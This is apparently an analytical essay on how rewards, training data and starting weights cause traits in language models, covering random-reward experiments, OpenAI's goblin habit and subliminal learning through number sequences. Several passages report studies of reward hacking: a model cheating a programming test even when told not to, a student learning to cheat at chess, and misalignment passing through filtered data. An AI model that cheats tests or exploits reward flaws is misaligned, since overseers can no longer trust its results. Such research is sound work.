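Random rewards behave much like a background condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues varied the probability that a response would earn a reward. With a probability of 0 there are no updates, so the score stayed the same. With probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, even though at 0.001 only about one group of responses in sixty would contain any reward. The probability can take many values, but the score either stayed the same or improved by roughly the same amount.

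Answering Calcott's question requires comparing models. The next table shows how training changed the share of answers containing code in three models that wrote code from the start. Only the first was more accurate when it wrote code. OLMo2-7B-SFT is OLMo2-7B after supervised fine-tuning.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo2-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose, then fell | Fell | Fell |
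| Majority vote | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Wrong | Rose | Fell | Did not fall |
| Format | Rose | Did not fall | Did not fall |
| Random | Rose | Did not fall | Did not fall |

The same reward had different effects on different models. The majority-vote reward made code more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and less common in the other two. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B, which never wrote code, did not start under any of these rewards. In Calcott's terms, the starting model is instructive, because it controls how code-writing responds to the reward.

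These models differ in corpus, size and much else, so the table doesn't show which difference was responsible. Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints are a better intervention on the weights, since they share a network design and nearly all their training. But the starting weights don't explain everything. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, all 16 runs started from the same model, but one reached 80 per cent while most can have changed very little. Chance made the difference, presumably including which responses happened to earn a reward. Although the rewards are random, each run receives a particular sequence of them, and nobody can tell beforehand which sequence will help.

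The choice of reward also affected how a single model solved problems. After 150 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 93 per cent of its answers with format rewards, 82 per cent with random rewards and 47 per cent with correct rewards. Its accuracy rose in all three cases, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The reward was therefore more like a permissive cause of whether the model improved than of how it solved the problems.

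Calcott's method leaves us to choose which cause to treat as controlling the other. We can ask how the weights change the effect of a reward, as above, or how a reward changes the effect of the weights. For example, differences between starting models matter a great deal with the random reward, but they would hardly matter with a reward that gave every model the same habit.

### When the content of the reward matters

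Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any response that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was right. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. They also steered OLMo2-7B-SFT away from code by rewarding the format only in answers without Python. Its accuracy rose by 8.9 points, whereas it fell under format rewards alone. Both runs started from the same weights, so the extra condition in the reward was the actual difference-maker between the two results.

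Faulty checkers can accidentally control a model's wording. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an AI judge tended to approve responses that began with stock phrases. After training with that judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In an arithmetic experiment, researchers deliberately made a checker accept any response that contained "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent without the fault. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent.

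In that arithmetic experiment, the loss of accuracy depended on the product of how much the word improved a response's reward and how often the model had used the word before training. If the model had never used the word, the product would be zero. Here the roles of the weights and the reward are nearly reversed. The weights allow any word the model already uses occasionally to become a habit, and the reward determines which one does. The weights still affect how strong the habit becomes.

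A developer who can reward any of a thousand such words has something like a dial with a thousand positions. By Woodward's standard, this gives much more specific control than changing the probability of a random reward, even though both change the same part of the training recipe.

The content of the reward can matter for mathematics too. On Wu and colleagues' fresh arithmetic problems, correct rewards led to improvement, random rewards to no reliable change and inverted rewards to rapid decline. We would expect this order from the rewards' J values of 1, 0 and −1. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved on MATH-500 with almost any reward. So the reward can be nearly permissive for a model's score on one test and largely determine its score on another. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) likewise argue that correct rewards promote sound reasoning and reduce lucky guesses, against the view that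 they only help a model find solutions it could already produce.

But the effect of even correct rewards depends on where training starts. Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards to two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5 per cent of the synthetic problems. In their best runs, one reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent. Across many checkpoints, correct rewards did little for those from early in pretraining and became effective for later ones, while random rewards produced large gains only for checkpoints taken after midtraining had begun. Whether the content of the reward makes a difference therefore depends on how far the starting model has developed.

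Training prompts can matter even when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Some runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never rose above 23 per cent. The instruction contained no problem or answer to learn from, so it is another good candidate for a permissive cause.

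The amount of training may also affect the answer. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight graphics processors. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, argued in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the results support the view that post-training mainly draws out what a pretrained model can already do. But Lambert expected much larger runs to teach new behaviour. He guessed that post-training had used 1 to 3 per cent of the computing for OpenAI's o1 and 10 to 30 per cent for its successor, o3. If Lambert is right, experiments on a university budget will make rewards look more permissive than they are in the largest developers' models.

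## The goblin habit in successive OpenAI models

The random-reward experiments used small models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is about the models behind ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one optional personality. The habit also appeared in responses to people who had not chosen that personality, and in a later model that never offered it.

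### How OpenAI traced the habit

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for both words to be included in a check for verbal tics. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent, to 2.75 times its previous level, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed. It does not say how common "goblin" was to begin with. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, complains about the missing absolute rates and confidence intervals.

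GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users were seeing the word in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in one place. ChatGPT had an optional personality called Nerdy, which worked through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt told the model to be playful and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without it:

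(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI had also used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning. When it compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. During training, the words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI applied the reward only with the prompt.

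By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI released it on 23 April without the Nerdy personality, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in its fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

### The feedback loop

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop:

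1. The reward gives high scores to playful responses.
2. Some of those responses happen to contain a goblin. The score applies to the whole response, so training makes the goblin more likely along with the rest.
3. The model therefore produces more goblins in later training outputs.
4. OpenAI uses some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model trained on the examples produces goblins more readily still, which gives the reward more of them to act on.

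A slight preference can have a large effect over many updates. Suppose that one playful response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and that each update multiplies the odds by 1.01. After 300 updates the odds are about 20 times as high, so about one response in 50 mentions a goblin. If the same updates have the same effect without the prompt, a rate of one in 80,000 rises to about one in 4,000. The habit has then spread in the sense OpenAI describes, since both rates have grown by about the same proportion, but goblins are still about 80 times as common with the prompt as without it.

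Fine-tuning data can carry the habit into the next model. A simple formula for this is

g′ = (1 − s)h + skg

Here g is the old model's goblin rate and g′ is the new model's, assuming the new model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do. The old model wrote a share s of those examples, and h is the goblin rate in the rest. The factor k is the goblin rate in the outputs the developer keeps, divided by the rate in the old model's responses generally.

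Suppose that s is one half, k is 3, and both g and h start at 1 in 10,000. The rate per 10,000 responses rises to 2, then 3.5, then 5.75 over three generations. If the developer then removes the reward and k falls to 1, the habit continues but becomes less frequent, with rates of about 3.4, 2.2 and 1.6 in the next three models.

GPT-5.5's habit grew instead, so reusing a representative sample of old outputs would not explain it. Either something was still favouring goblins, or the sample was not representative. For example, suppose 5 per cent of the reused outputs came from the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the rest. The reused outputs as a whole would then mention goblins nearly five times as often as the old model's responses without Nerdy. OpenAI has not said how much Nerdy output it reused, or whether GPT-5.5's own training included the Nerdy reward.

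### With and without the personality

To apply Waters's definition, we first have to choose a population. One option is the set of responses that GPT-5.4 gave while the Nerdy personality was available. The system prompt and the mentions of goblins both varied among these responses, but users chose the personality themselves. People who want a nerdy mentor may ask more questions about fantasy games, so some of the 78-fold difference could come from their questions.

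OpenAI's retirement of Nerdy in mid-March is a better test because it removed the prompt for everybody at once. Goblins and gremlins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. If the prompt explained the whole difference, and the overall percentages held for this model, mentions of goblins should have fallen by about two-thirds. A smaller fall would suggest that users' interests also mattered. Because a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions appeared without the prompt, it isn't *the* actual difference-maker in this population, though it is probably *an* actual difference-maker.

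Every response came from a model that had already been through the same training, so the reward is not an actual difference-maker between the Nerdy responses and the others. The concentration of goblins in one personality gave OpenAI a good reason to examine the reward, but the same concentration would have arisen if the prompt alone had encouraged goblins. The reward may still pass Ward's test, which allows a uniform cause to explain variation, because without the reward GPT-5.4 might have been just as playful with fewer goblins.

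Outsiders can make a similar comparison with GPT-5.5. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Gizmodo). It also published a command that removes this instruction, so anyone can give Codex the same tasks with and without the instruction while the weights stay the same.

### Training outputs and the missing comparison

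OpenAI's audit of training outputs held the task fixed and examined how differences in an output's wording affected its reward score. Because the audit did not vary the reward itself, it does not show what difference the reward makes to the model.

The word "goblin" itself may not have raised the score. Outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, which is what OpenAI meant the reward to encourage. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem", leaving the rest of each output unchanged, and scoring the outputs again.

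To show that the reward caused the habit, OpenAI would need to compare at least two training runs that started from the same weights and differed only in the reward. It did not report such an experiment. Tracking how often goblins appeared during training is weaker evidence, because a different reward or some other part of training could have made them more common both with and without the Nerdy prompt.

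Varying the strength of the reward would also show whether the trait changes by degrees with it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar test using direct preference optimisation. A trait became steadily more pronounced as the researchers put more weight on a term that encouraged it, with a slight loss of general ability. General sycophancy hardly responded to such changes, apparently because the data contained too little signal about it, so a reward can give fine control over one trait and almost none over another.

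### Retraining small models on goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained models to mention goblins, using supervised fine-tuning rather than rewards. They instructed a language model to mention a goblin in every answer to a set of ordinary questions, kept only the answers that did, and fine-tuned small open models on those answers under different system prompts. They then tested each model under prompts that its training had not used.

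After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of its responses under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under other prompts. Training under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt had a much narrower effect, with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under others. So a habit learned in a nerdy context doesn't automatically spread to every other context.

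However, earlier training can make the habit spread. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under another prompt. The table shows the percentage of responses with goblins, averaged over three choices of the later prompt.

| Goblin training | Under the later prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
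| Under the later prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Both, in that order | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training under the later prompt alone had almost no effect on the rate under other prompts. When it followed the earlier training, it raised that rate from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. In Calcott's terms, the starting weights controlled how far the effect of the later training spread.

This suggests one way OpenAI's loop could have sped up. Once goblins were in the general fine-tuning data, another round of Nerdy rewards may have spread them further than the first round did. But all of Zhao and colleagues' goblin examples contained the word "goblin", whereas OpenAI's reward favoured it only indirectly, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to OpenAI's models.

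A habit learned from rewards under one prompt can also appear under another. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a test that it could cheat. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat.

Penalising changes in how the model responded without a system prompt prevented most of this spread. In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested. In a goblin experiment with Qwen3-4B, a similar penalty reduced the rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56 to 61 per cent. The goblin examples were the same with and without the penalty, so another part of the training procedure determined whether the habit stayed in its original context.

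### From one release to the next

The Nerdy personality prompt made a large difference within one release, but it can't explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned more goblins than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had already withdrawn it from GPT-5.4 and never offered it with GPT-5.5. If we compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before the withdrawal, the prompt should have made the older model mention goblins more often, which would work against the difference between the two models.

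The creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are a more plausible cause. But they are an actual difference-maker between the two models only if their frequency differed in GPT-5.4's data, and OpenAI does not say how often goblins appeared there. The models may also have differed in their corpora, rewards, starting weights and much else. The comparison supports OpenAI's claim that the habit grew, but not any particular explanation of why.

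Outside evidence also supports the growth. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. LM Arena confirmed the habit with a plot of creature words in successive GPT models, and it had not added any instruction against creatures.

The post's tests show that a comparison between models depends on which trait is measured. The author asked each model ten times for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". With no system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, the author took the small number of goblins in these and other short tests as evidence against an origin in human feedback. But choosing "goblin" as a favourite word is evidently a different habit from using it in metaphors, and GPT-5.5 could do the first less often while doing the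 second more often.

A retraining experiment could separate the effect of the reward from that of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI would start four models from the same weights, train two with the Nerdy reward and two without it, and filter the creature words out of the fine-tuning examples for one model in each pair. With several runs of each version, it could see whether either cause was enough by itself to produce the habit and whether the two strengthened each other.

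OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, which is sensible if the aim is to get rid of goblins. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August. Even if those models never mention a goblin inappropriately, we can't tell from that whether the reward or the examples in the data had kept the habit going, because OpenAI changed both.

### When a reward becomes text

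Suppose that OpenAI's explanation is right and that, in a simplified case, a developer trains model A with a reward that favours goblins, then trains model B on A's outputs without that reward. If we compare A with a version trained without the reward, the reward is the actual difference-maker. If we compare B with a version trained on A's outputs with the goblins filtered out, the goblin text is the actual difference-maker. The reward isn't one in this comparison, because neither version of B was trained with it.

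A's reward is still a cause of B's habit by Woodward's test, because without it the text would have mentioned goblins less often. The reward acts through the text, so the two are not alternative causes. We can analyze each causal step separately, as Waters did with DNA and RNA, but here one of the steps runs from one model to the next.

Fine-tuning examples are part of the post-training recipe, so the change OpenAI documented was from one part of the recipe to another. The habit would move into the corpus if A's outputs entered B's pretraining text. This could easily happen, since people post ChatGPT's answers online and developers often mix instruction data into late pretraining. The same habit would then come from the recipe in A and from the corpus in B, even though it started with the same reward. OpenAI has not reported that this happened with GPT-5.5.

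Nothing quite like this happened in the biological cases, since a fly's splicing factors do not become part of its offspring's DNA. That it can happen in models counts against any general rule that treats training recipes as instructive and corpora as merely permissive, or the reverse. Rewards and texts still play different roles in training, but either can give a model the goblin habit.

The move from reward to text can make a habit more frequent, but it cannot make the original reward more specific. If A's reward (R) affects B's trait (T) only through the text (D), then

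I(T; R) ≤ I(T; D)

provided that we consider only the texts those rewards would produce. Suppose that A's developer chooses among eight equally likely rewards, each of which makes A favour a different creature. If the text preserves the choice perfectly, the reward supplies 3 bits about which creature B will favour. If a filter removes four of the creatures, half of the rewards leave B with no favourite, and the reward supplies only 2 bits. B may nevertheless mention the remaining creatures far more often than A did. (The example assumes that filtering out a word also removes the preference, which is not always so, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies an owl preference passed on through filtered number sequences.)

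### What GPT-5.5 may have inherited

OpenAI's account of the goblins does not say which weights GPT-5.5 started from. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* suggests that GPT-5.5 did not simply continue from GPT-5.4. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5's code name, and the podcast CoRecursive quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Spud "a new base, a new pre-train".

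If OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 from random weights, the habit must have reached it through data or scores, or developed again during its own training. Brockman's remark most naturally means that OpenAI did start from random weights, but it doesn't quite rule out reusing some older ones. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, said in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that he could not discuss exactly what went into the model.

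The starting weights of the earlier models are uncertain too. The Next Web's description implies that none of the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 had a fully retrained base. They may have shared a base, but OpenAI could have started each model from that base or from the previous finished model. Starting from the finished model would have passed on any goblin habit already in its weights, even if the new data contained no goblins.

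The goblin habit might also have affected how other habits spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then trained it to be sycophantic under a particular prompt, the sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the goblin training. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

If OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's intermediate checkpoints, it could narrow down where the habit came from without retraining anything. It could give the base model passages to continue, count the creature words, and repeat the test after each stage of post-training. If goblins became common only after supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples would be the likely source. If the base model already mentioned them unusually often, OpenAI would have to look at the pretraining corpus and any weights it had reused.

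## A preference passed on through number sequences: subliminal learning

OpenAI could at least search its fine-tuning data for the word "goblin" and remove the examples that contained it. Experiments on subliminal learning show that such a filter can fail, because a model can pick up a preference from another model's outputs even when nothing in them mentions it. This happens most easily when both models started from the same weights, so the data and the starting weights seem to produce the trait only together.

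### Owls and numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, with a system prompt or, in some experiments, by fine-tuning it. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any response that did not fit a strict format. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than the original model did.

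Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so the experiment also included a control student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control. The students started from the same weights and had the same kind of training, so the data is the actual difference-maker between them.

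The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Misalignment could pass in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They read many of the examples and had language models search for signs of the trait, but neither method reliably found any. A developer who read the training data to find the source of an owl preference would therefore probably rule the data out. Only an intervention, such as replacing the numbers with those from a neutral teacher, would reveal the mistake.

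Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. The trait did not reliably pass between most pairs of different GPT models either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, accordingly limits the effect to models with "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

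### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and a teacher began with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version shows why. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models started from, and δ the small change that gave the teacher its love of owls, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ. Let J be a table of how much each of the model's outputs changes when we slightly change each weight. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the square of this difference changes the student's weights by

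Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To find out whether the student has moved towards the teacher, we compare the direction of Δ with that of δ:

Δ · δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. The input does affect how far the student moves.

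If the student started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides δ, and it would have a different J. It could still learn to imitate the teacher's numbers, but the change in its weights need not resemble δ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point by treating the teacher as essentially a random network. A love of owls shifts the teacher's numbers in an arbitrary way, and training on those numbers produces a love of owls only in a student with the same internal structure. The base model is a little like the transfer RNA in Weber's thought experiment, because the same message has a different effect under a different code.

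The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait, because a model can move slightly towards its teacher without coming to prefer owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an idealised single step and describes inputs for which almost nothing transfers, even though the teacher and student start with the same weights. Finally, the theorem gives a sufficient condition for the student to move towards the teacher, but doesn't show that the condition is necessary.

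Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a more detailed mechanism. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, and that the student learns a similar vector. Almost none of the trait passed to the student when they kept the prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activity, and the trait passed again when they replaced the prompt with the vector. The vector is therefore a causal link between the prompt and the student's trait.

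On this account, the vector has some effects that any reader would recognise, such as talk of cats, and others that are specific to the model, such as a slight shift in its choice of numbers. Filtering removes the recognisable effects but leaves the model-specific ones, which have little effect on a different model. The shared weights also limit which traits can pass to the student. The vector could not make the model name four of the 16 animals, including the raccoon and the frog, and students did not learn to prefer any of those four.

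### Four pairings

Suppose that a developer has two base models, A and B. The developer makes an owl-loving teacher from each, has each teacher write a dataset of numbers, and trains a student on every combination of dataset and base model. In an idealised case, the trait passes only when the two match:

| | Student built on A | Student built on B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from A's teacher | Prefers owls | No preference |
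| Numbers from B's teacher | No preference | Prefers owls |

If the four pairings are equally likely, half the students prefer owls, so our uncertainty about the trait is 1 bit. As in one version of the invented models that flattered users, knowing either cause alone removes none of it, and knowing both removes all of it. With T for the trait, D for the data and W for the starting weights, we can divide up the bit in two ways:

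I(T; D, W) = I(T; D) + I(T; W | D) = 0 + 1

I(T; D, W) = I(T; W) + I(T; D | W) = 0 + 1

This is a complete interaction. Neither cause makes any difference on average, yet exchanging either one always changes the outcome. An analysis of variance would attribute all the variance to the interaction, which clearly illustrates Lewontin's warning. Unlike in the flattery example, a known mechanism could produce something like this pattern.

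If the developer builds every student on A, the dataset alone determines whether a student prefers owls. The data carries 1 bit and the starting weights carry 0, because they don't vary. If every student is instead trained on numbers from A's teacher, the starting weights carry 1 bit and the data carries 0.

In an intermediate case, nine in ten students are built on A and the two datasets are still equally common. A student trained on numbers from A's teacher then has a 90 per cent chance of preferring owls, and one trained on numbers from B's teacher has a 10 per cent chance. The data alone now carries 0.53 bits, while the weights alone still carry 0. The data's earlier score of zero therefore depended on the two base models being equally common, just as the score for DNA depended on how often polymerase was present.

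Real students don't divide so neatly into those with the preference and those without it. Suppose all the students share the teacher's base model, and half are trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal and half on neutral numbers. If the first group names that animal in 60 per cent of its answers and the second in 12 per cent, the training data carries only about 0.19 bits of information about whether a single answer names it. We could restore the full bit by counting a student as having the trait if it names the animal in more than, say, 30 per cent of its answers.

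### When the base models do not match

The idealised table also has no transfer between A and B, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some. Most of their detailed tests used Pythia models with 160 million weights, which are tiny by current standards but exist in versions that differ in known ways. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and measured the probability each student assigned to the animal's name.

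Some of the published Pythia models were supposed to start pretraining from different random weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that these models had the same initial weights, so they had to train new ones. If they had not checked, they could have mistakenly reported transfer between models with different initial weights.

The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every control student, and the median increase in probability when it was.

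| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the models in the top row meet the condition of the theorem, which concerns the weights at the start of fine-tuning. All the other pairs had diverged during pretraining, even if they began it with the same random weights. The gap between 35.3 and 6.0 points therefore shows how much the order of the same pretraining documents can matter. Among larger models from the OLMo family, the median was 9.6 points for pairs with the same base model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for every other kind of pair. Sharing only the initial weights gave these larger models no clear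 advantage.

Transfer between different base models is real but usually weak. The medians are higher than the typical effect because they leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after the student had trained for so long that it had become worse at predicting ordinary text. But there were exceptions, including one run in which the probability rose by 61.1 points although the two models shared neither initial weights nor data order.

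Some models are also better teachers or better students than others, regardless of which model they are paired with. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes a test of five Pythia models that differed in their initial weights and data order. Each acted as a teacher by choosing between two ordinary answers to each question while a steering vector inclined it towards entertainment. Students trained on these choices drifted into writing about films and television, but sharing the teacher's base model gave no clear advantage. Two of the five seemed able both to teach the trait and to learn it, and the others were poor at both.

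Suppose the trait passed if and only if teacher and student both came from that pair of models. It would then pass in 4 of the 25 pairings. The data alone would carry 0.25 bits, the starting weights alone 0.25 bits, and the two together 0.63 bits. If the trait instead required teacher and student to match, it would pass in 5 of the 25 pairings, and the data and the starting weights would each carry 0 bits alone and 0.72 bits together. The two causes interact in both patterns, but only in the matching pattern does neither carry any information alone.

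Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in the pretraining of a single model. They could predict the strength of transfer fairly well by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student, then correcting for how close together the two checkpoints were. This method accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the Pythia models, and 90 to 97 per cent on held-out results.

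If we ignore the correction, replacing a teacher with one whose number is four times as high quadruples the transfer to every student. On a logarithmic scale, the effects of teacher and student then add up, which is the exception Lewontin allowed. We can say how much difference each one makes without specifying the other, but only as a ratio. So even a strong interaction between data and weights doesn't always prevent us from comparing their effects.

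The starting weights also matter less when the data has a meaning that other models share. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that ordinary-looking text can pass on a positive attitude to New York City, Catholicism or Stalin from one model family to another. Tang and colleagues had student models write their own text and learn from the probabilities that a teacher gave to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered every word, including "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer.

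Examples that contain the word "goblin" would likewise have much the same effect on any base model, so GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from them whatever its starting weights.

### Adapters and system prompts

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how researchers fine-tune the student. LoRA's rank setting determines how many parameters it adds. They found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights.

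Calling the effect an artifact now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues passed on a preference in Pythia while training all of the student's weights. Using the same learning rate at every rank also partly explains why the effect rises and falls with rank. With a suitable learning rate and many more number sequences, a preference can pass to the student at every rank and in full fine-tuning. LoRA isn't necessary, but it evidently makes the effect easier to produce with a small dataset.

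Nief and colleagues' results on system prompts are harder to set aside. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student either Qwen or ChatGPT. They then asked about its favourite animal under each prompt. At rank 32, the percentages of responses that mentioned a wolf were:

| Name in the training prompt | Asked as Qwen | Asked as ChatGPT |
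|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 |

This is surprisingly close to the idealised table, except that two prompts have to match, rather than a dataset and a base model. If the four pairings are equally likely, the training prompt alone carries 0.01 bits of information about whether a response mentions a wolf, and the prompt used for the question alone carries 0.08. Together they carry 0.47 bits, so most of the information is available only when we know both.

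The numbers' effect on the student's favourite animal therefore depends on suitable training settings and a familiar prompt as well as the right starting weights, and a change in any of these can remove it. In Woodward's terms, the data's influence is not very stable.

### Which trait passes

The four pairings concern whether an owl preference passes, but a teacher could have loved something else. Suppose that each of the two base models supplies eight teachers, each with a different favourite animal. A student acquires its teacher's favourite if the base models match and no favourite if they don't. With all the combinations equally likely, half the students have no favourite, and each animal is the favourite of one student in sixteen:

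H(T) = ½ × 1 + 8 × (1/16 × 4) = 2.5 bits

The dataset now carries 1.5 bits by itself. Knowing which teacher wrote the numbers leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty, about whether the student acquired that teacher's favourite or none. The starting weights alone still carry 0 bits, so the two causes are no longer symmetrical. A match between the base models determines whether the student acquires a preference, like the power switch of a radio, and the teacher's preference determines which one, like the dial.

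In practice, number sequences control which preference a student acquires rather imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, animals or cities. They measured how much the training raised the probability of every possible answer, not just the teacher's favourite. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, an answer other than the teacher's favourite gained the most.

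The gains were not random. Related traits tended to rise together, and in 508 of the 900 cases at least one member of the same group, such as another shade of red, gained more than the teacher's own trait. With a teacher that preferred vermilion, the student's probability of answering "red" ended up roughly 50,000 times that of a control student, while its probability of answering "vermilion" was only about 1.2 times as high. (Such large factors are possible because the original model nearly always answered "blue".)

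By Woodward's condition INF, the data is less specific if teachers that prefer vermilion, crimson and red all produce students that say "red". With 30 equally likely colours, the data could supply log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the colours fell into six equal groups and the data passed on only the group, it would supply log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Zhao and Zhong always used the same base model for teacher and student, so a mismatch between base models can't explain the loss of precision.

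Number sequences can still pass on fairly complicated habits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none of those with male names or no names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

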